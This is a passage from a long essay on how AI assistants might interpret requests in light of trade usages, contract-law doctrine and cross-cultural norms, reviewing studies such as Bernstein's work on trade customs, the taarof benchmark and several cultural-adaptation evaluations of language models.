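Courts are stricter with established traders. In the second Hurst appeal, the judges said they would presume that Lake knew the trade's usages because it had handled meat scraps for so long. A federal appeals court applied the same presumption in *Porter v. Rabinowitz* (1947). Newcomers may have less protection under the Uniform Commercial Code than Friendly gave them. The Code covers usages of a trade in which the parties "are engaged", as well as usages they are or should be aware of, and a company in its first week is arguably engaged in its trade.

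### Whether traders agree on their customs

In *The Myth of Trade Usages* (2018), Lisa Bernstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that traders share as many customs as these rules assume. Bernstein describes four American industries of the early twentieth century: hay, grain and feed, textiles, and silk. Merchants in each dealt with one another repeatedly over many years, so customs ought to have developed. But when their trade associations tried to write the customs down, they found wide disagreement. Hay dealers could not agree on what a bale was, or whether its size or its weight mattered. One proposed a nine-month deadline for requesting certain freight charges, and another proposed fifteen days. Textile merchants had worked within three blocks of lower Manhattan for over thirty years, but they took eighteen years to produce 39 pages of rules.

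Bernstein found similar confusion in a survey of grain and feed traders around Amarillo, Texas, in the late 1990s. Seventy-two per cent of them said there were unwritten practices they expected their trading partners to follow, but at first none could name one. After further questions, 65 per cent gave an example. Half of those examples were already in written industry rules, and most of the rest were maxims such as "Follow the golden rule."

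The survey is weaker evidence than the argument over bales, because people can follow a norm without being able to state it, as they do with conversational distance. A trader who cannot name a usage may still notice when someone breaks it. But "bale" can't work as a shared measure if some dealers mean a size and others mean a weight. Part of that disagreement was regional, since a large bale in New England differed from a large bale in the West. This suggests that some customs existed but covered a smaller area than the trade did. An assistant that knew how "the hay trade" used the word might still order the wrong bales for a particular farm. Regional differences are harder to use as an explanation for the textile merchants, because they were neighbours.

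In *Custom in the Courts*, Bernstein (2015) also studied how courts decide that a custom exists, using the sales cases on trade usage indexed under the Code from 1970 to 2007. In just over half of those that went to trial and ended with a finding of custom, the only evidence was testimony from the parties or their employees. Expert witnesses appeared in at most 31.5 per cent. Nobody in any of the cases offered statistics on how often traders followed the practice. In one dispute over used farm machinery, an employee of the defendant answered "no" when asked whether sellers customarily gave warranties on used combines, and said nothing else about what the trade did. Hurst's evidence was better than usual because it included two independent traders and a chemist.

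Courts also give custom more weight than the Code's ranking seems to allow. Bernstein found that judges tend to treat a usage as consistent with an express term unless it completely negates that term. She concludes that courts should rely much more on the written words, at least in contracts between businesses.

Defenders of custom reply that courts save merchants trouble when they fill the gaps in contracts with terms most merchants would have chosen. According to Gillette (2004), these defenders think that custom is widespread in commerce, and that Bernstein has at most found some conditions in which relying on it works worse than the alternative. Bernstein herself says her findings may be too limited to disprove the usual assumptions.

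Bernstein's case against the courts applies only partly to an assistant. As Gillette summarises it, she thinks merchants follow customs as a sign of cooperation but want judges to enforce the contract as written. A merchant might accept a slightly underweight delivery from an old supplier without complaint, but insist on the exact weight in court. An assistant that handles the merchant's daily orders is helping with the cooperative relationship, so it should probably follow the custom even if a judge should not. Bernstein's evidence that traders disagree about their customs matters whether the assistant is handling orders or settling a dispute.

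### When judges look beyond the trade

Where the parties share no special usage, courts turn to broader standards. Under a rule reprinted in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, words take their generally prevailing meaning unless the parties intended something else, and technical terms take their technical meaning within their field. But a generally prevailing meaning can be local too. *Buffalo Wild Wings wins legal debate* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the American restaurant chain won a case in February 2026 against a customer who had discovered that its boneless wings contained no wing meat. Many Americans know "boneless wings" as the name of a dish, but a visitor who had never seen the phrase on a menu might reasonably expect wing meat.

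Other general standards also depend on trade practice. Under the Code, a merchant with the right to set a price must set it in good faith, which Bernstein notes includes observing reasonable standards of fair dealing in the trade. What counts as a "reasonable time" to act also depends on commercial standards. But reasonableness can also limit custom, since the English rule about brokers and the New York rule about outsiders both exclude unreasonable usages.

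The cases therefore support local norms most strongly on the meaning of words and quantities. Concern for other people would not have revealed that 2,500 shingles could count as 4,000. The limits on an agent's authority depend more on general expectations, such as the expectation that an order for books does not give away a right to sue over bullying. Those expectations may come from values that all humans share, but the cases show only what English and American judges thought a reasonable person would understand. The right to a trial is also a legal institution that many societies have arranged differently.

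### Why an AI assistant is not like a human agent

Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a computer program cannot be a legal agent, even when it acts as a go-between. AI developers could still copy the rules for human agents. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems be designed to follow the legal rules that would apply to them if they were human, and that methods of legal interpretation be adapted for situations the rules do not cover. They caution that legal concepts built around human minds, such as intent, may not fit these systems.

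Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Like Paul's order for books, this instruction has unstated limits. Agency law offers a way to think about these limits, but principals usually enforce them on human agents through pay, supervision and the threat of legal action. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on AI agents, because people cannot interpret their decisions and they act at unprecedented speed and scale. The worker who walks round the vase expects trouble if she breaks it, but an AI system has no wages or professional licence to lose, so its builders need another way to make it give weight to the implied terms.

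The rules about newcomers also fit AI poorly. Courts presume that traders know their trade's usages because people who work in a trade generally hear about them. A language model may have been trained on every published rulebook in the textile industry and still lack what a new clerk picks up in the first week. It also has no trade or town of its own. Kolt and colleagues point out that designers who want an AI system to obey the law must choose whose law, and that the candidates include the places where its servers, developer, user and the people it affects are located. Customs raise the same problem. For contracts, the Code offers a partial answer: usages of the place where part of the work happens can govern that part. An assistant in Toronto that orders flowers for a funeral in Osaka could follow Osaka's customs for the delivery, but the rule would not settle whose customs should decide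 what the card says.

The largest difference concerns the standard of the reasonable person in the agent's position. Judges can use this standard without explaining how such a person knows that a request to deliver a package does not include selling a house, because both they and the agents they judge are people. The standard combines shared human concerns, local knowledge and the ability to learn what is expected, and a judge rarely needs to separate them. Someone building an assistant has to supply all three in some form, and cannot learn from the cases how much of each the assistant needs.

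Courts also decide after the damage has happened. Judge Friendly had both sides' witnesses, the cables, the market prices and the regulations, and still had to settle the case on the burden of proof. An assistant has less evidence, but it can ask its principal which kind of chicken to buy before it places the order.

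## How far requests and norms differ between cultures

Nearly all the judges and traders in these cases were English or American, so what they thought any reasonable person would understand may hold for all people or only for those in these two countries. To find out, researchers have filmed people asking for help in their kitchens, tested foreigners on Persian etiquette and searched three centuries of anthropologists' reports.

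Cross-cultural studies bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people everywhere share certain values. The second is that they rank those values alike, and so would make the same choice when two of them conflict. The third is that they interpret requests alike, so that the same words in the same setting would mean the same thing to people from different societies. An assistant's first task is to interpret the request, but most of the large studies are about values.

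### Passing a knife in eight languages

*Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 41 hours of video showing 363 people with their relatives, friends and neighbours in everyday life. They spoke Murrinhpatha (in northern Australia), Siwu (in Ghana), Cha'palaa (in Ecuador), Lao, Italian, Polish, Russian or English. The researchers set no tasks and were mostly absent during filming. They found 1,100 occasions on which one adult sought another's immediate help, counting any sign of a need, from saying "I need a knife" to visibly struggling to reach a light switch.

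People sought help every 2.3 minutes on average. They did so about every 1.7 minutes while cooking or doing housework, but only every 7.7 minutes when they were just talking. Once Rossi and colleagues allowed for the activity and the number of people present, language made no significant difference to how often people sought help. In the 950 cases where they classified the final response, people helped 752 times, refused 90 times and ignored the request 108 times. Relatives were no more likely to help than friends or neighbours. People who refused usually gave a reason, such as being busy, and only 16 of the 90 refusals included the word "no" or an equivalent.

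The differences between languages were smaller. Murrinhpatha speakers' odds of ignoring a request were about three times the average. The researcher who recorded them speculates that ignoring people developed there to deal with "humbug", the local word for persistent demands for goods and services. English and Italian speakers more often said something like "sure" before helping. Rossi and colleagues connect this with these speakers' habit of asking "Can you bring me a knife?", which invites an answer, while speakers of other languages more often say "Bring me a knife." Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, likewise found that the children helped in different ways.

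The recordings are good evidence that people in very different places expect small favours and grant them. They are weaker evidence that these people would understand one another's requests, because Rossi and colleagues included only interactions between people who knew each other, and left out visits to shops or offices. The helper could also often see what the other person was doing. A Lao villager who saw an Italian trying to cut an onion without a knife could probably guess which tool to pass, but an assistant that receives a typed request usually can't see what the person is doing.

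The Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which the linguists Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper led in the 1980s, compared requests in Hebrew, Canadian French, Argentinian Spanish, Australian English and German. Many requests are conventionally indirect, meaning the speaker asks about the listener's ability or willingness, as in "Could you clean up the mess?" According to *Request strategies across languages* (2013), a blog post that draws on this research, speakers chose such wording over half the time in Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish, and much more often in Australian English. CARLA, a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that Australians also used more softeners than speakers of Hebrew, Canadian French or Argentinian Spanish. It gives the example of a request to present a paper a week early that begins "I was wondering if you could possibly". In role-plays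 analysed in *Linguistic Politeness in Britain and Uruguay*, English and Spanish speakers also differed in how directly they asked.

These results seem to conflict with those of Rossi and colleagues, who found that commands were more common than questions overall in the languages they studied. This is probably because the requests were different. Rescheduling a talk for a colleague is a much bigger imposition than passing a knife to a sister, and people tend to be more direct with those they know well.

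Differences in directness can cause offence, but they rarely hide what the speaker wants. An Australian who hears "Give me your notes from yesterday" may think the speaker rude, but still knows which notes to hand over. But wording affects how urgent or important a request sounds, and a listener cannot always correct for this by noticing which language the speaker is using. *Requests and apologies in two languages among bilingual speakers* gave Hebrew-dominant and English-dominant bilinguals the same 36 situations in both languages. Each group carried the habits of its stronger language into its weaker one. An English sentence may therefore follow Hebrew conventions, and a listener who judged it by Australian standards would think the speaker more impatient than they were.

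### The taxi driver who declines payment

In other cases the listener can completely misunderstand what the speaker wants. In taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness, people often say something different from what they mean. At the end of a ride in Iran, a taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreign visitor might thank him and get out without paying. An Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying.

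Suppose a passenger in Iran tells an assistant, "Settle up with the driver," and the driver offers the ride for free. If the assistant thanks him and accepts, the driver goes unpaid and the passenger looks stingy. The assistant could make this mistake even if it valued fairness and generosity as much as anyone in Iran does.

A foreigner also cannot rely on a simple rule such as "always refuse at first". *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee whose boss gets up to pour himself coffee and offers the employee some. The employee should decline before accepting. But when an employee brings everyone at a meeting a traditional tea from their own culture, the chief executive should accept at once, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

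The researchers wrote 450 short scenes of this kind, covering topics such as gifts, payment and compliments. About 70 per cent call for taarof, and it would be out of place in the rest. Each scene gives the setting, the two people's roles and what one of them says, and the person or model taking the test replies as the other. They took the expected replies from academic and cultural sources, and five native Persian speakers reviewed them. The researchers then gave 30 scenes to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who learned Persian in families living abroad) and 11 non-Iranians. They also tested five language models from 2024 on the full set.

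| | Replies as expected, scenes that call for taarof (%) | Replies as expected, other scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five language models, in English (range) | 34–42 | 76–93 |

Gohari Sadr and colleagues infer that recognising when taarof is appropriate takes deeper cultural knowledge than recognising when it is not. The scores also have a simpler explanation. Someone who had never heard of taarof and took every remark at face value would do well on the scenes that don't call for it. Native speakers departed from the expected reply in nearly a fifth of the scenes that call for taarof, so Iranians do not all apply the custom in the same way. With only 11 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap of almost 40 points between native speakers and non-Iranians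 is large.

The non-Iranians' explanations suggest that many of them were trying to be polite. In one scene, a man invites a friend to his home, and the friend suggests meeting at the friend's own instead. Persian etiquette expects the man to persist, as a sign of respect. One participant gave way for this visit so that the friend would not think them rude. An Iranian would also try to avoid being rude, but this participant did not know what would seem rude in Iran. In another scene, a host who has offered chocolate several times says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest should accept a piece out of respect, but one participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

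The models had the same trouble. An automatic politeness checker rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but where taarof was called for, only 41.7 per cent of its replies met Persian expectations. Some replies also followed the custom for the wrong reason. When a woman in a restaurant offered to pay, GPT-4o insisted on paying because men customarily do, although the etiquette in that scene is the same for both sexes. Some non-Iranian participants reasoned the same way. Because the test scores only the reply, it can overstate how well a person or a model understands the custom.

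When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, every model did better. On the scenes that call for taarof, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2. Llama 3 and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text, gained 12.8 and 11.0. The English scenes already named Iran as the setting, and removing the name made little difference to the three larger models. These models could evidently apply a good deal of taarof in Persian but often failed to do so when the same scene was in English, so that ability would be of little use to an Iranian who writes to an assistant in English.

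Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt also raised Llama 3's score from 37.2 to 57.6 per cent on test scenes that call for taarof. Training it on labelled replies raised the score to 59.0 per cent. The best method, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised it to 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' score. The model also improved on the scenes where taarof would be out of place, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. Even a small model can therefore learn a local custom quite well from a few hundred examples, if someone who knows the custom supplies them.

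### What sixty societies praise

Studies of values find much more agreement. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess.

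To test this, they searched an archive of anthropologists' reports for passages about morality in 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions. They read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 cases in which a report presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. In 961 of these cases, the report presented the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one anthropologist wrote that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs showed that people in Chuuk approved of respecting property.

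This is strong evidence against the view that moral values vary without limit. It does not show that all 60 societies hold all seven values, because the reports often didn't mention a given value. Curry and colleagues found approval of respect for property in 54 societies, but approval of dividing disputed resources in only nine. They plausibly attributed much of this variation to how much anthropologists had written about each society. Their coding rules also made approval fairly easy to find, since a mere mention of "family loyalty" counted. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom praised the data but objected that morality covers more than cooperation. He doubted, for example, that any culture is indifferent to what happens to a loved one's corpse.

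The seven values are also too broad to settle many requests. Nearly every society respected property, but societies varied considerably in who could own what, and in some, people could own other people. Helping one's group was one of the most widely shared values, but the coding rules counted "adopting local conventions" as a way of doing so, and someone who held that value would still have to find out what the local conventions were.

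Shared values may also apply mainly to people nearby. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* describes respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people generally condemned a wrong less severely if it happened far away, happened long ago or had the approval of local authorities. This supports the earlier worry about the assistant that takes goats from the next village, since people in both villages could sincerely condemn theft but mean only theft from their own neighbours.

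### How societies rank the values they share

Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly. But from the reports, they got the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently. Some put family before the wider group, and others did the reverse. In some places the duty to take revenge was overwhelming, while in others people cared more about keeping the group together.

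Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, measured such priorities directly by surveying 25,422 people in 90 societies with questions that set one value against another. One question asked what a person should do if they must either cause someone pain or be disloyal to their own kin. Societies scored higher the more they prioritized protecting individuals over loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ranged from 1.3 in Sweden to −1.9 in Ethiopia.

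The same request can mean different things depending on how the person making it ranks her values. Suppose a manager's cousin has applied for a job at her company, and she tells her assistant, "See what we can do for him." If she puts family first, she may want the assistant to get him an interview whatever his qualifications. If she thinks fairness to the other applicants matters more, she may only want someone to answer his questions promptly. She cares about both family and fairness in either case, so an assistant that knew only this could not tell what she wanted.

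In the main part of the survey, on everyday norms, participants rated how appropriate it is to do 15 things, such as eating, singing, arguing or kissing, in ten situations, including a funeral, a library and a bus. The ratings put the 150 combinations in a similar order across societies. Participants also largely agreed on why a behavior was inappropriate. They thought kissing in a job interview was vulgar, laughing aloud in a library was inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema made no sense. Eriksson and colleagues then compared the half of the societies that scored higher on protecting individuals with the half that scored lower. The two halves' judgments of what was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless had correlations between 0.88 and 0.96.

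Those figures probably overstate the agreement between any two countries, because each half averages the answers of dozens of societies. The participants were also young, averaging 27 years old, and more than half were students. The choice of behaviours is a larger limitation for interpreting requests. To compare 90 societies, the researchers needed behaviours that make sense in all of them, and they asked local collaborators to flag any that did not. Such a survey can show that people nearly everywhere disapprove of singing in a job interview, but it is bound to miss a custom such as taarof, which has no counterpart in many of the countries.

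Within this common pattern, societies that put individuals first were more permissive overall, particularly about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that inconvenienced other people. Norms had also changed since a survey in the early 2000s. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies with comparable data, and listening to music on headphones had become more acceptable in nearly all of them, while flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in most. An assistant that relied on an old etiquette guide could therefore be wrong about current norms, even in the country the guide describes.

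People who agree that an act is wrong may still disagree about what excuses it. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told 322 people in ten societies short stories about a theft, a blow, a poisoned well and a broken food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others the act was an accident or the person had a reason to avoid it. Overall, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. The difference was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. On the Fijian island of Yasawa and among the Himba of Namibia, intent and motive had no significant overall effect.

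All ten societies judged a man less harshly for hitting someone in self-defence, or because the other man was in the way when he was trying to put out a fire. None excused him for hitting a weak person to toughen him up, even if he sincerely believed, against the view of his community, that this was praiseworthy.

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that the importance of intentions varies within every society according to the kind of wrong. They therefore argue against dividing cultures into those that care about intentions and those that do not. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings disaster on the community whether or not the couple knew they were related. But if someone kills a neighbour's chicken, the same people distinguish sharply between an accident, which calls for an apology and repayment,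 and a deliberate act, which leads to a village assembly and punitive damages.

Suppose a man takes his neighbour's bag by mistake and tells his assistant, "Put things right with him." In Los Angeles, returning the bag with an explanation would probably be enough. In places where people excuse mistakes less readily, the neighbour may also expect a gift or payment. If Barrett and Saxe are right, the assistant should probably find out how people there deal with a bag taken by mistake, because a general description of the culture could easily mislead it.

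### From shared values to a shared reading

These studies are fairly good evidence that people share some values, but also evidence that they rank them differently. Neither finding settles whether people interpret requests the same way. A listener who knows a speaker's values knows which outcomes the speaker would welcome, but still has to work out which one the speaker is requesting. The taxi driver, for example, would welcome both payment and a gracious passenger, but only someone who knows the custom can tell that when he offers a free ride, he is inviting the passenger to insist on paying.

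People who rank their values the same way can still read the same words differently. Two women might both put courtesy to a host above saving money or time. Each receives a dinner invitation that says "Please don't bring anything" and tells her assistant, "Get whatever we need for Friday." In one woman's town, hosts mean the invitation literally and find a present awkward. In the other's, every host says this and every guest brings sweets anyway. The first woman's assistant should buy nothing, and the second's should buy sweets.

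People can also understand a request without agreeing about values. A Swede and an Ethiopian who disagree about whether loyalty to kin matters more than avoiding pain would both know what to do if someone at the table asked for the salt. How much the listener needs to know about values or customs depends on the request. For many small practical requests, seeing what the speaker is doing may be enough.

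None of these studies refutes Lewis's idea that people share a single underlying set of values. Iranian drivers and foreign passengers may differ only in their histories. But even if Lewis is right, a passenger still has to know what the driver's upbringing taught him to say.

Shared values probably make local customs easier to learn. Once someone explains the driver's offer to a foreign visitor, the visitor doesn't need to be told that leaving the driver unpaid would be unkind, and can guess that a shopkeeper who waves away payment also expects it. Prior training may have similarly helped Llama 3 improve after only 12 examples, although some of what it had learned was probably specific to Iran. These experiments cannot show how much shared values contribute, because both the people and the models started with some knowledge of what humans care about.

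## How AI systems serve people from unfamiliar and minority cultures

An AI system can fail someone from an unfamiliar culture because it never learned the local norms, or because it learned them but doesn't apply them. Users may not be able to tell these failures apart, but developers need to, because the remedies differ. More training data about a country helps a model that hasn't learned its norms, but may do little for one that has learned how people in Dhaka greet their elders and still answers every user as if they lived in the United States.

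### Knowledge that stays unused

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese about the colour of pumpkins, it answered "orange", but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. The researchers gave seven models questions with two possible answers, such as which of two names is more likely "here". In one condition, the question was in English and followed a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". In the other, the question was in Turkish, and the language was the only clue to the country. They did the same for Russian, French and Bengali.

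Most models did better when the prompt named the country, usually by more than 10 percentage points. The improvement was 35 points for one version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 points for a version three times as large. In Bengali, it reached 68 points for Aya 8B, a model designed to be multilingual.

That gap shrank greatly for every model and language when the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the question. Poor Bengali could explain part of the gap, but one word can't give a model Bengali or the customs of Bangladesh, so the models must already have contained much of the knowledge. In the taarof tests, however, writing in Persian helped the larger models far more than naming Iran did, so developers can't count on any one cue to bring out a model's cultural knowledge.

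A model may also stop applying what it knows once it has a task. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) introduced CASA, a test of web agents, which are programs that browse websites and act for a user. The test covers shopping and discussion forums in 17 countries. In one task, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. Many people there consider a clock an unlucky gift because "giving a clock" sounds like a Chinese phrase about sending someone off to their end, so the agent is supposed to warn the user.

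When GPT-4o answered such requests outside the web environment, it acknowledged the norm in 18 per cent of the shopping cases and 57 per cent of the forum cases. When it worked as a web agent, it did so in about 8 per cent of each. In another part of the test, the user asked only for a gift, but every item on the shop's page was a clock. Agents went along with misleading pages like this more than 40 per cent of the time.

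These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The drop within GPT-4o is still informative, because the model had the same knowledge in both settings. Better prompts raised GPT-4's scores as an agent from about 5 and 6 per cent to 32 and 53 per cent. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results from other research, in which models could recognise that countries have different values but often failed to adjust their advice.

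### Health advice for people who only hint at their norms

Few users tell an assistant their culture, and many follow only some of its norms. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola et al., 2026) tests whether models can work out from earlier conversations which norms a person follows. Its norms come from Mosaica, a collection of cultural profiles that experts compile with the communities concerned. The researchers used a language model to extract 13 to 20 norms per culture, and the values behind each, from Mosaica's health profiles of Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese people, then checked the results by hand.

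They then invented ten people for each culture and gave each one a random selection of its values. Let A(v) be +1 if a person holds the value v and −1 if not. The person's attitude to a norm N is an average:

μ(N) = the mean of A(v) over all the values behind N

The person follows the norm if this number is positive, avoids the norm if it is negative, and is neutral if it is zero. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions is based on two values, respect for authority and politeness. A person who holds both values follows the norm, a person who holds neither avoids it, and a person who holds only one is neutral.

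This method at least allows people from the same culture to differ, but it treats indifference as rejection. Only one value, religious adherence, underlies the norm of eating halal food, so the method counts every Afghan without that value as someone who avoids halal food. Many of them would presumably eat it without thinking about it.

Each invented person had 18 conversations with an AI, three of them about health. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept hints such as "Namaste". Practices such as deferring to elders came up directly, while communication habits showed only in the person's style. Models then read these conversations and answered 52 questions from real health forums for each person. For every norm the person followed or avoided, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how a reply should account for it, and later judged whether each reply followed the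 recommendation. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that the replies followed.

| | Norms the person follows: no information | With conversations | Told the norms | Norms the person avoids: no information | With conversations | Told the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
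| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 23.7 | 38.2 | 46.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 1.8 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 25.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1.4 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 28.6 | 43.7 | 0.9 |

(The paper's description of the experiment lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the five models, but its results are for DeepSeek-R1 instead. Qwen often produced long reasoning and no reply when it had extra information, which probably explains its 0.9 per cent.)

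The models seem much better at respecting the norms people avoid than the ones they follow, but they can meet a recommendation about an avoided norm without adapting to the person. A reply that never mentions family elders suits someone who wants them left out, even if the model didn't notice this wish. GPT-5.2 met 47.3 per cent of the recommendations about avoided norms when it knew nothing about the person, and the conversations added only about four points. Varadarajan and colleagues also attribute the difference to a Western default, and they found that models adapted less to people who followed more of their culture's norms.

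The scores for followed norms are probably too harsh, because the checklist covers every norm that a person follows or avoids. The Chinese norms, for example, include avoiding appointments on the 4th, 14th and 24th of the month and being reluctant to donate organs. A doctor who answers a question about a rash may have no reason to mention either. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 considered relevant to more than 90 per cent of the norms, but GPT-5.2 seems to have judged relevance generously. The judging of replies was also rough, since two people who checked 50 of them agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64 per cent of the time and with the other 62 per cent.

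Comparing the columns is safer than relying on any single score. When the researchers told the models each person's norms, four of the five did much better on the norms people follow, so much of the failure came from missing the hints in the conversations. Yet even the best model met barely a quarter of those recommendations when told the norms, and missing knowledge can't explain that shortfall. On the norms people avoid, all five models did worse when told the norms than when given only the conversations. Perhaps mentioning a norm makes a model more likely to apply it, even to someone who rejects it.

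### When the prompt states the norm

If a model has local knowledge but doesn't use it, the obvious remedy is to state the norm in the prompt. This works very well when the statement is true. For *The Culture Within* (2026), Arif, Danisman and colleagues wrote 9,261 scenarios from published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party in Indonesia, where people generally don't open gifts straight away. Three models gave free-form advice, and two others judged whether it matched the documented norm.

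| What the prompt stated | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) | Qwen 3.5 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the culture | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| The country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| The country and the true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| The country and a false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

The first row combines countries with very different results. When no country was named, the models' advice matched the norms of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues also compared each model's internal state with and without the country named. Naming the United States changed that state least, so a model given no country was already close to the state it would have been in for an American user.

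The last row shows how easily a false statement overrides what a model has learned. The researchers took scenarios where Llama had given the right advice from the country's name alone. When they added a false norm, Llama still gave the right advice in only 25.5 per cent of them. When they blocked its attention to the words of the false norm while it wrote its answer, the figure rose to 88.9 per cent, so the model still had the correct information. Results for Gemma were similar.

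The apparent source of the claim mattered most. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, the three models gave the right advice between 5 and 7.5 per cent of the time. When the user added a doubt about it, the models did so 43, 60 and 91 per cent of the time. An assistant that looks up an etiquette page before acting is therefore likely to trust the page even if it is wrong.

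Arif and colleagues found that ordinary training on correct advice for each country made the models even more likely to accept a false norm. When the training included examples of false norms, the models gave the right advice in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, including for countries they had not seen in training. But they also became somewhat less willing to follow true norms or a genuine request from a person in the scenario. The researchers warn that such a model could dismiss someone who accurately describes a custom of their own community. This is a serious problem for minorities in particular, because the user may be the only good source the model has.

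In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use one model to propose the relevant norms and another to write the reply. They trained the first model on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. The examples include people who had followed a norm, broken it or not yet acted, so that the model would learn to recognise the norm in any of these situations. The second model receives the proposed norms with each request and needs no new training. When asked for sunscreen advice, for instance, it adds advice about suitable local clothing.

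A small responding model mentioned at least one expected norm in 76.8 per cent of its replies to 483 cultural questions, up from 52.4 per cent. Replies improved with all 14 responding models that the researchers tried. Simply retrieving similar norms from the training examples slightly lowered the score on these questions, so a norm had to fit the case to be useful.

It is less clear that the special training was necessary. Two people also scored a sample of replies to 50 questions, and 73 per cent mentioned an expected norm with the trained model, compared with 75 per cent with an untrained version that had seen three examples, a difference well within chance. On the full set, norms from Claude Opus 5.5, which had no special training, led to higher coverage (84.3 per cent) but also to more claims that did not match the expected norms. Zhang and colleagues point out that their system can't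 resolve conflicts between norms or indicate its confidence in one. A confident mistake by the first model would reach the second as a stated norm, and the models in *The Culture Within* had difficulty rejecting stated norms.

Neither paper really separates shared values from local norms. *NORMCRAFT* covers only norms. *The Culture Within* comes closer, because for 3,495 of its scenarios the prompt could also include a value, such as the importance of not offending others, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. On these scenarios, stating the value alone worked no better overall than stating the country alone, but stating the two together worked 8 to 13 points better than the country alone. Adding the value helped little once the prompt gave the country and the norm.

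This pattern fits the idea that an assistant learns what matters from a value and what to do from a norm. But the experiment varied only what the prompt stated. The models had already learned a great deal about human concerns from their training text, and the researchers could not remove that knowledge to test whether a model could apply a norm without it. A language model had also chosen each value by reading the norm, so the value was a hint about the answer.

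### Cultural defaults and stereotypes

Suppose a woman in Kabul asks an assistant to schedule a month of tablets, one with each meal, and the month is Ramadan. If she is fasting, a schedule based on breakfast, lunch and dinner would be useless to her. An assistant that gave her one would be applying its cultural default, the culture whose norms it uses when nothing in the request points to another. She might conclude that she has to choose between her medicine and her fast.

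Suppose a woman in Leeds asks an AI assistant to schedule her medication, and it moves every dose to before dawn or after sunset because the name on her account is Afghan. She doesn't fast, so the new schedule may be worse for her health, and she has learned that the assistant treats her differently because of her name. Varadarajan and colleagues cite research in which models responded as if people followed the majority culture associated with their names. They also cite work in which models inferred people's backgrounds from their language and relied on stereotypes even when people had stated their actual backgrounds.

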